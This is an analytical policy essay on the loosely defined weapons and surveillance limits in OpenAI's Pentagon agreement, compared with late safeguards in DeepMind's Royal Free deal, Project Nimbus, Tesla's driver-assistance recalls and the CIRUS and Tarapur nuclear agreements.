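The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require manual human control. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and explains that human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible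 term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation.

American officials have defended this flexibility in international talks and declined to accept fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a "critical gap" because even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

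Read literally, the clause might therefore never apply to a weapon that complies with the directive. A court could read "human control" more loosely, as shorthand for the judgment that the directive requires. Even then, a tester would have no standard for how much judgment is enough.

The contract comes closer to a testable term when it repeats the directive's demand for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Under the directive, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for more input. It must also be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. Testers could observe all of this, but the directive as the Congressional Research Service describes it sets no maximum failure rate.

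Within the Pentagon, senior officials must also approve these weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for "urgent military need". Congress must receive notice of any waiver, so some record would exist outside the department. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, such as an AI system that attacks computer networks by itself.

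### The two surveillance bans

The text that OpenAI published on 28 February barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and orders listed just before. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means "and according to whom". On a plain reading, monitoring under almost any constraint would comply.

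The listed authorities do little to narrow this. Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that one of them, Executive Order 12333, was the basis for programmes that collected data on millions of people. Under another, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade.

The word "private" left another gap. Axios pointed out that it would have let the Pentagon use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told one user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept showed that this was wrong. A declassified 2022 intelligence report describes such purchases, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.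 In Altman's question session, Mulligan instead said that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" but that its ban on mass surveillance was a binding condition of use.

The 2 March amendment has two sentences. The first states that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using commercial data about people.

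A hypothetical case, adapted from one of Laperruque's scenarios, shows where the disputes lie. The Pentagon buys phone-location data for a stretch of the border to find foreign smugglers. An analyst asks an OpenAI model to list every phone that crossed a certain valley at night, and 300 of the phones belong to Americans. Has the Pentagon broken the contract?

### What "intentionally" leaves out

The analyst was looking for foreigners, so the Pentagon could call the data on Americans "incidental". Intelligence agencies use this term even when they expect a programme to collect Americans' data, and they regard the collection as lawful because the Americans were not the target.

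Laperruque cites the US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were American, the military would have obtained data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "intentional" surveillance. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card".

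There is a case for a qualifier about intent. If a single American's data in an answer counted as a breach, the military could hardly use the system on foreign intelligence. But intent is hard to test for because it doesn't appear in a log. If two analysts typed the same request and received the same answer, their logs would look the same even if only one of them had broken the contract.

Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract either defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or sets procedures for handling those results whenever they appear. With either change, a checker in the border case could count the Americans in the answer and see what the analyst did with their data, without having to establish the purpose of the search.

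### Does searching count as surveillance?

According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. It has used this distinction to defend warrantless searches for Americans in data collected under FISA. On this view, the analyst in the border case has not conducted surveillance.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, expects the Pentagon to take a similarly narrow view. He doubts it would apply the word even to an OpenAI model that built dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque independently raises a similar concern, based on the government's record.

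The amendment gives OpenAI a reasonable answer, because it covers the "use" of commercially acquired data as well as its purchase, and searching data is a way of using it. However, it covers use only as a means of tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published text defines none of these terms. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could imply watching someone over time, so one could argue that a single search falls outside the ban.

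### Does "consistent with applicable laws" limit the ban?

Tillipman writes that these opening words could either make the ban conditional or reinforce it. If they make it conditional, the Pentagon may carry out any domestic surveillance that the law allows. That includes buying Americans' data from brokers and analysing it with AI, which Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune is lawful today. If the words only reinforce the ban, it applies even to surveillance that the law permits.

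Tillipman favours the narrower reading, because the Pentagon interprets the laws the agreement relies on. EFF adds that the government has often interpreted the law loosely and then fought to keep the courts from reviewing those interpretations. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, a source told The Verge that every one of OpenAI's terms comes down to whether a use is technically legal.

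But the sentence on commercial data is evidence for the stronger reading. The law already lets the Pentagon buy and analyse this data, so if the ban went no further than the law, the reference to commercial data would add almost nothing. Courts usually try to avoid reading a contract term in a way that gives it no effect. The counterargument is that the sentence records only what the Department "understands" and does not state a separate prohibition.

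On the wording alone, OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument here. But in practice the Pentagon would apply its own reading first, and any ruling against it would probably come long after the search. The same facts in the border case could therefore be a breach or entirely permissible, depending on how someone later interpreted three phrases.

### Does citing today's laws freeze them?

Both versions rely on existing law, so a change in the law could weaken them. OpenAI says the contract prevents this by referring to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Mulligan said the company had accepted "all lawful uses" on condition that the contract set out the laws constraining the Pentagon, because laws can change.

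The published text only partly supports this. The only document it dates is Directive 3000.09, whose 25 January 2023 version it cites in the sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" don't show which version applies, because they are part of the laws' names and stay the same when Congress amends them.

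Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, partly agreed with both OpenAI and its critics. Kahn reports that he thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but not to its weapons policy, which it can change "whenever it wants". Jain saw nothing in the February text to stop future changes to the policies. *All Lawful Use* likewise objects that the Pentagon can rewrite many of the relevant rules itself, although OpenAI meant "lawful" to refer to the law at signing.

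For weapons, the critics' reading fits the published words better. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, it could argue that the ban had narrowed too, and OpenAI would need support from the unpublished text to insist on the old policy. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, so at least the change would not go unnoticed.

Even a successful freeze would fix only the wording of the rules, which the government could still reinterpret. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never publicly explained how its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The question became more pressing in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but no independent court has ruled on the purchases. An outside checker would need to know how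 the government reads the law to tell whether a search complied with that reading.

### What public pressure changed

Altman told staff that the new language came "in addition to everything else", according to TechSpot, so the February clauses remain in force. The amendment improves on them by explicitly covering commercially acquired data and dropping the word "unconstrained". It also omits the word "mass", which appears in OpenAI's own red line. A checker therefore need not decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", because deliberately tracking one American would violate the terms.

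The exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may be the most testable gain. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that Mulligan named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. A list of account holders would show whether any of the three had access.

The exclusion is also stricter than an earlier assurance. Before the amendment, Mulligan reportedly said that the contract excluded work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence gathering. That assurance did not cover the Defense Intelligence Agency's work under Title 10, which governs the military. Excluding the whole agency rules out its work under either title, though this doesn't extend to other agencies.

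There may still be ways around the exclusion. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff could use the system as members of a joint task force, or ask another part of the Pentagon to run searches for them. OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion, but did not quote a clause. Carson told The Intercept he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said a real restriction would be in the contract, not in a tweet.

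OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, and said the update addressed this, according to TechRadar. Bullock called the new wording "a significant improvement" on surveillance. But the improvement was almost entirely in how it described what the Pentagon must not do. The published amendment added no error rate, independent checker or new consequence for a breach.

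Public pressure also improved only the part of the agreement that had drawn the most criticism. Altman said he had wanted to make the surveillance terms especially clear because "there was so much focus on this". OpenAI announced no change to the autonomous weapons clause, and Bullock noted that the amendment did not claim to address it. The two sentences added on surveillance took only a few days, but they covered a subject that the public understood and that the Pentagon said it had no wish to pursue. It would have been harder to agree on a test that quickly, because people would have had to write sample requests and decide how many errors to accept.

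Nolan reports that some OpenAI staff and independent analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. Such a review could have established whether the missing definitions existed, without making the contract public. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but on 3 March she denied on X that she was "obligated to share contract language".

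## Where else have AI systems been sold before their safeguards were defined?

In three cases years before the Pentagon agreements, a deal or sale went ahead with an important safeguard missing. A London hospital trust handed over patients' records before it had finished assessing the privacy risk. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the power to enforce their own rules when they agreed to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Tesla sold driving software without an agreed standard for how well it had to keep drivers attentive.

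### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospitals

In July 2015, clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public hospital group, approached Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind about building software with the trust's patient data. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. Streams applies a simple decision tree that the whole NHS uses, as Royal Free London has pointed out, and contains no AI. But the original contract gave DeepMind identifiable patient records and did not prohibit it from using AI on them.

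The early dates in the table come from *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), and the later ones come from the trust, DeepMind and the regulators.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2015 | Google and the trust sign an eight-page agreement to share patient data |
| 8 October 2015 | A privacy impact assessment begins |
| 18 November 2015 | Records start flowing to a data centre that Google has hired |
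| December 2015 | Live tests of Streams begin; an NHS body reviews the security of the data centre |
| February 2016 | DeepMind announces the project without mentioning how much data it holds |
| 10 November 2016 | New contracts replace the 2015 agreement |
| 17 November 2016 | Date of a new privacy impact assessment |
| January 2017 | Clinicians start using Streams to treat patients |
| July 2017 | The UK's data protection regulator finds that the trust broke the law |
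| May 2018 | The law firm Linklaters reports on its audit |
| July 2019 | The regulator closes the case |

Other accounts differ slightly. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, has the parties signing on 30 September, and the barristers Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024) place a first bulk transfer in October. The order is the same on any of these dates: the parties signed before the privacy assessment began, and DeepMind had the records before the trust completed it. "This is not how things should work," the regulator commented in the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. (ICO stands for Information Commissioner's Office.)

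The 2015 agreement set few limits. DeepMind said publicly that it was working only on kidney injury, but the contract also allowed tools for diagnosis and treatment "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". DeepMind also promised that nobody would link the records to Google accounts or products, but Powles and Hodson found little or no legal basis for that promise in the agreement. They were concerned that a public assurance does not bind a company as a contract does, though they did not doubt DeepMind's sincerity. Some of OpenAI's statements about its Pentagon deal have the same problem.

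*Royal Free* (2017), the ICO's summary of its ruling, says the trust did not properly tell patients about the test. The trust also failed to show why DeepMind needed 1.6 million people's records to test one app. According to the ICO's letter, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the contract did too little to ensure that DeepMind would process "only the minimal possible data".

The trust had relied on implied consent, which lets NHS staff share a patient's details without asking if they do so for that patient's own care. Acute kidney injury affects just over one in six in-patients by the trust's figures, so as many as five in six might never need the app, although Powles and Hodson warn that this share is very uncertain. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian (2018), added that the tests could not count as care because clinicians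 could not yet rely on Streams.

Royal Free London replied that testing was a safeguard. The trust had used real data to check that the app displayed patient information accurately, and said, "No responsible hospital would ever deploy a system that hadn't been thoroughly tested." Caldicott agreed that such tests matter. But the trust could have settled the legal basis, and how many records the test needed, before sending any. In later research projects with other London hospitals, DeepMind and its partners anonymised the data and obtained approval before starting work. Anonymous data would not have suited Streams, which has to tell clinicians which patient is in danger, but an earlier assessment would probably not have stopped the app from working.

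DeepMind and the trust started fixing the arrangement before the ICO ruled. They stopped using Streams for several months from July 2016 to register it as a medical device, which they should have done before the live tests. In November they signed contracts that DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, called "far more comprehensive". A letter from the trust's medical director, Powis (2016), lists a privacy assessment dated a week after the contracts. It should have come before them, though the listed document may have been the final version of an assessment already under way.

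DeepMind accepted part of the blame. Suleyman and King wrote that, in their hurry to be useful, they had underestimated the NHS's rules on data and had treated Streams as a tool for clinicians, for which they did not need to answer to patients or the public. "We got that wrong," they said. They also noted that the ICO had raised no concerns about data security.

The ICO could then fine organisations up to £500,000, but it asked the trust to sign an undertaking instead. The trust had to establish a legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. The Linklaters auditors concluded that the trust was now using Streams lawfully and that DeepMind could use the data only for Streams. They still wanted DeepMind to accept a duty to warn the trust if its instructions broke data protection law, according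 to DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*.

The late safeguards therefore worked for the continuing service, which nurses said saved them up to two hours a day. But the ICO did not close the case until three years and eight months after the record transfers began, and nothing could undo the original disclosure. The Court of Appeal also dismissed a compensation claim on behalf of about 1.6 million patients, as Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) reports.

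In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott objected that Linklaters' audit had judged confidentiality by whether a clinician's conscience would be troubled, when the test should be what patients reasonably expect. She also questioned whether the trust needed so much data even to run the finished app. Because nobody had settled the standard beforehand, the parties had to argue about it after the event.

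### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to Israeli government bodies, including the security services and military units. It runs for an initial seven years.

The Israeli government dealt with Google's and Amazon's usage rules before it signed its contract with them. The Intercept (2024) reported that, according to an overview on the government's procurement website, "adjusted" terms of service replace the companies' standard ones. The contract also bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, according to an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*.

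An internal Google report obtained by The Intercept (2025) warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. Google could not limit which services or information the defence ministry and security agencies moved to its cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the laws that applied to them, which resembles the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. Israel also has exclusive legal jurisdiction over the project, so a dispute about what the law allows would go to the customer's own courts.

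Google says Nimbus does have rules. Its spokesman Atle Erlingsson told The Intercept that the company had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern the contract, and that "Nothing has changed." In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, another spokesperson, Anna Kowalczyk, said the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". The statements are consistent with the documents if "our" terms means the adjusted terms. The statements don't address the report that Google may not act on a breach.

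In early 2024, an Israeli army department reportedly told Amazon that it was uploading 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to run facial recognition on them with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* relayed these findings from The Guardian in November 2026 but did not say whether Nimbus covered the upload. Amazon's cloud division replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers, and the army declined to comment on its contracts. If the report is right, Amazon could have known about the project without inspecting the photographs, because the customer had told it.

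### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft kept the power to withdraw services from Israel, which Google and Amazon reportedly gave up. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to surveil Palestinians. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) recounts that Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and by 25 September had disabled a set of services to a unit of the defence ministry.

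Microsoft's rules bar customers from using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith, also claimed a broader freedom: "We decide what products and services to offer to our customers." Pentagon leaders objected to this same freedom when Anthropic tried to keep its own limits.

Smith said that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the press reports. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Capital Brief. A cloud company needs records like these just to bill customers. They show which account used which service, how much it used, and in which data centre.

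Suppose a customer keeps 10,000 terabytes of audio in a Dutch data centre and runs most of it through a transcription service. The billing records would show the volume, the location and the use of transcription, but not whether the recordings came from a call centre or from tapped phones. To find out, the vendor would have to open the files, which customers have good reasons to forbid, or hear from someone who knows. Billing records are therefore much more useful for supporting an allegation than for prompting one, and Microsoft began its review only after journalists had published their allegations. A company that screens each request to a language model, as OpenAI says it does, would see more.

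Unnamed Israeli military officials told Israeli news outlets that cutting off the unit had done no damage, and that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data first, Lawfare reports. The officials had an interest in playing down the loss, but the unit had seven weeks between the first article and the cut-off to copy its files.

Still, the case shows that a vendor can act without ending the whole relationship. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The decision ended its part in the surveillance but may not have reduced the surveillance itself, because a customer can take its data to another supplier.

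### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD) as an option in 2016. In October 2025, its website still said that FSD steers, changes lanes, follows a route and parks under the driver's supervision, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and also leaves the driver responsible.

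Autopilot's safeguards include the driver's attention and whatever maintains it, such as a cabin camera and a series of warnings. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but no federal standard specified how quickly Autopilot had to warn a distracted driver or how often it could fail to do so.

Tesla carried out two large recalls in 2023. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, which Tesla can often make by sending new software to the car. The February recall covered a test version of FSD that could break traffic rules at junctions. The December recall covered Autopilot and followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*. Its officials raised their concerns with Tesla in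 meetings from October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall on 12 December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

In that filing, as quoted by NHTSA, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla also described the problem as misuse in the heading of its own notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. Tesla could foresee that people would stop watching a car that usually steers itself, although drivers who ignore instructions bear some responsibility. The recall reached back to cars built in October 2012.

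Tesla had installed the December recall's software update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear that the update made drivers more attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after learning of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

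The crash count is weak evidence because 20 crashes among two million cars could mean that the update failed or that it prevented many others. Telling which would require comparing crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is more informative because it compared the same behaviour under both versions, although it covered only one way of defeating the system.

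A performance standard would have given both sides something to check in advance. As a hypothetical example, it might have required the first warning to come within ten seconds in at least 99 of 100 trials with the camera covered and no hands on the wheel. Tesla could have run that test before releasing the update. Instead it promised to improve controls that "may be insufficient", without specifying how much improvement would be enough.

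In October 2024 NHTSA also began investigating FSD in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another inquiry, into 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. Tesla had not commented when Xinhua reported the inquiry, but it updated the software that week.

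The public still learns little from the crash records. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal crash in which Tesla's own data showed that driver assistance was on. The next month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more such deaths in federal records. Driver assistance did not necessarily cause these crashes, and redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to judge whether it did.

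On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. It had certified that they met every applicable federal safety standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification, partly to see how much Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The regulator is again checking after the vehicles have gone into service, though Tesla plans to expand gradually, which limits how many people are exposed in the meantime.

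A smaller complaint concerns a rule that is easier to check because it sets a number. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied only three video links and reported no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate fully. But anyone with a speed measurement and the posted limit could tell whether a car broke the rule.

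### Why one remedy would not have fixed all of them

The Royal Free needed a legal assessment because, even if Streams had passed every accuracy test, the trust would have had no lawful basis for sending 1.6 million people's records to DeepMind. An assessment costs little compared with a multi-year investigation, but it protects patients only if the trust completes it before sending the data.

A legal assessment would have done little for Nimbus, since Google's internal report had already described the problem. Better measurement would not have been enough either, because Google reportedly could not suspend the service even if it could count every use that broke its standard policy. A vendor has to negotiate the right to suspend service before signing, because a customer who already has unrestricted service gains nothing by accepting limits. As Microsoft's case shows, that right is also of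 limited use if the vendor can't find out about breaches.

Tesla had no such difficulty acting, because it could change the software in two million cars remotely, but it and NHTSA had no agreed measure of success. Unlike the Royal Free's assessment, a performance standard introduced years late can still protect people on future journeys if someone tests the product against it.

One deal can have several of these faults. OpenAI can terminate its Pentagon agreement, which puts it in a stronger position than Google reportedly has under Nimbus. But there is no published standard for OpenAI's safety stack, and in that respect the agreement looks more like Tesla's recall.

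## What happened with earlier dual-use technologies?

Governments faced similar choices before AI, when they exported nuclear reactors and licensed private imaging satellites. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. Canada gave India a reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, a term it left undefined, and India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosive. The United States later demanded wider inspections from countries that had already bought its nuclear equipment, and India refused. The US government wrote limits on satellites into each operator's licence, some of them specified in metres, and this approach worked better for a time.

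### The CIRUS reactor

On 28 April 1956, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, as foreign aid. India would provide the site and local labour and use the reactor for peaceful purposes only, according to a summary of the agreement in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The agreement took effect the day it was signed, although the two governments had not yet decided which of them would supply the fuel. They were to decide this before the reactor was ready to run.

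The same year, the United States agreed to supply heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. A State Department (1970) telegram dates the sales contract to March 1960 and quotes it as limiting the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

Such a reactor also produces plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or form the core of a bomb. India separated the plutonium in a plant it had built itself, partly from American designs, and no foreign inspectors checked that plant. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* notes that CIRUS was also outside international inspection. Canadian inspectors did visit CIRUS, and in June 1968 they saw data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). But the National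 Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes Canada's safeguards as minimal and says they left India wide scope to use the plutonium for explosives.

In April 1956, Canada had no standard inspection clause to copy, because governments were still negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear sites around the world. India also opposed inspection as an infringement of its sovereignty, so Canada might have lost the deal if it had insisted. But Canada and India didn't need an inspection agency to specify whether "peaceful" use allowed an explosion.

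### What "peaceful" allowed

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, useful for mining and moving earth, and said it had broken no agreement.

This argument was stronger than it may sound today. The United States and the Soviet Union had both set off nuclear explosives for civilian projects, such as releasing natural gas and creating lakes, so India could claim that its own device was peaceful too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had not signed, even has an article about sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions.

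The United States replied that peaceful explosives and weapons do not differ technically, because anyone can use either destructively, so it read "peaceful purposes" as excluding all explosives. That is the more sensible reading for a supplier worried about weapons, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006) notes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. But the US government told India of this reading in a formal note in November 1970, ten years after the heavy water contract. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, written three months after the test, treats the note as a warning against exactly what India went on to do. India never accepted the American reading, and one party cannot amend a contract by announcing its own interpretation.

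OpenAI's March 2026 amendment is better on this point because it records the Pentagon's understanding of the surveillance ban, but it leaves "intentionally" undefined, as "peaceful" was.

US officials foresaw the problem. A 1972 State Department intelligence assessment predicted that India would probably call a "peaceful" device consistent with its agreements, according to the Wilson Center, which holds a copy. In March 1972 David Schneider, who ran the department's India desk, told a Canadian diplomat that the US might respond to a test with a strong statement. Any punishment would depend on whether the test "violated existing agreements", according to the Wilson Center's summary of the conversation. That in turn depended on the meaning of "peaceful", which the US and India interpreted differently.

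On the day of the test, Schneider was at the US embassy in Delhi. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, written that day, Schneider (1974) reminded his ambassador of the heavy water promise and wrote that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, "we have a problem". He also found that Indian officials had not lied about their plans, since they had openly said they were studying peaceful explosions. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff wanted to confront India about CIRUS, because silence would undermine the American interpretation everywhere else. But they advised waiting until India had given assurances about the Tarapur plant, where the United States still had something to lose.

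Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it permanently in 1976. This hurt India's power programme, which had relied on Canadian designs, but Canada could not take back what it had already supplied. The CIRUS reactor kept running until 2010, and nobody could recall the plutonium that India had already separated.

A clearer definition would have been easy to write. When the Soviet Union sold India heavy water in 1976, it required India to rule out nuclear weapons and any other nuclear explosive, and to accept IAEA inspection. Under such a clause, India would have had to openly violate the agreement or get its plutonium elsewhere.

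A definition would still not have shown whether India was complying before the test. In 1972, Canada's nuclear regulator thought that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses, according to Schneider's cable. To use invented numbers, if a plant separates 100 kilograms of plutonium and its operators can account for it only to within 5 percent, 5 kilograms could disappear without the records looking wrong. That is close to the amount in an early bomb. An agreement would therefore need to state how large an unexplained loss inspectors may accept, much as a guardrail specification needs a miss rate.

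### Tarapur and the 1978 law

The Tarapur agreement of August 1963 was much more precise. General Electric would build two power reactors north of Bombay, and the US government would supply their enriched uranium for 30 years. India accepted American inspections of the plant, which the IAEA would later take over.

France offered India reactors without any inspection, but India chose partly inspected American ones because they came with a favourable loan, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. The United States had, in effect, paid for the inspections before signing. The inspections covered Tarapur and the material it used, but not CIRUS or the plants India was building for itself.

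India's 1974 nuclear test led the United States to demand more of the countries buying its nuclear exports. Paul Leventhal, who led a group campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005) that without the CIRUS reactor there would have been no new law and no "full-scope safeguards", its main demand. These are inspections of all a country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use nothing American, as the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* explains. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* made them a condition of exports after a grace period. It applied to existing customers as well as new ones, and directed the president to try to renegotiate the agreements already in force.

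For India, this meant new conditions on a 15-year-old deal. Its government refused to open its other plants and insisted that the United States honor its original fuel commitment. Congress had also promised that the United States would be a reliable supplier, but only to nations with "effective non-proliferation policies" (U.S. Code, 2014). Each side could therefore accuse the other of not meeting its obligations.

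The dispute came to a head in 1980 over a shipment of 38 tons of uranium fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over export licensing, voted 5–0 against the shipment, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). President Jimmy Carter overruled the commission in June, arguing that the United States had to show it was a reliable supplier. Carter also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

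Congress could still block the fuel if both chambers voted to. On 18 September the House of Representatives voted against the shipment by 298 to 98. Opponents said approving it would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, while supporters said Congress was really punishing India for its ties to the Soviet Union. Six days later, according to a State Department historical note, the Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One.

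Some of the campaigning confused the two plants. The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) told voters that India had used earlier fuel shipments to set off its bomb, but the plutonium had come from CIRUS. Tarapur was already under inspection, and India had kept to the terms there. The United States was threatening to cut off Tarapur because that was where it had leverage, and it hoped the threat would gain it access to the plants it could not inspect.

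The approach did not work. After the Senate vote, the White House said the decision would support its talks on bringing all of India's nuclear facilities under inspection (Carter, 1980, *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India*). India still refused. In July 1982, President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi announced that France would supply the fuel until the original agreement expired in 1993. France bought back the used fuel so that India could not extract its plutonium, which was a real gain, but India did not have to open its other plants. The dispute continued the next year, when India urgently asked for American spare parts for Tarapur and senators again objected, in *Senate Resolution 198* (U.S. Senate, 1983), that India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

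The demand for wider inspections had little force because another supplier was willing to take over. It might have had more if the United States had made it in 1963, when India wanted the loan, although India could still have chosen the French reactors.

### How other customers responded

India was an unusually determined opponent, so its refusal alone doesn't show that late safeguards fail. The fullest early assessment is GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review the law required after three years. US officials had tried extensively to renegotiate agreements, concentrating on the countries most likely to accept, but much of the work was unfinished. GAO found a "general foreign reluctance to renegotiate" and said the effort had apparently strained relations with some partners.

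The United States also let European allies keep trading under an exemption, and the president had to decide each year whether to extend it. GAO thought this annual decision might be an irritant that served no useful purpose. South Africa, like India, had still not accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities.

Elsewhere, twelve more countries, including Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia, had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the law passed, and Spain was moving towards full inspection. But GAO could not tell how much the law had contributed to this progress. It also warned that three years might be too short to judge a policy that depended on slow international negotiations.

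GAO advised that the government should require new partners to meet the higher standard, but could honour existing agreements while looking for chances to improve them. The drawback is that a country with a weak old agreement keeps its advantage for decades, and that country may be the one causing most concern.

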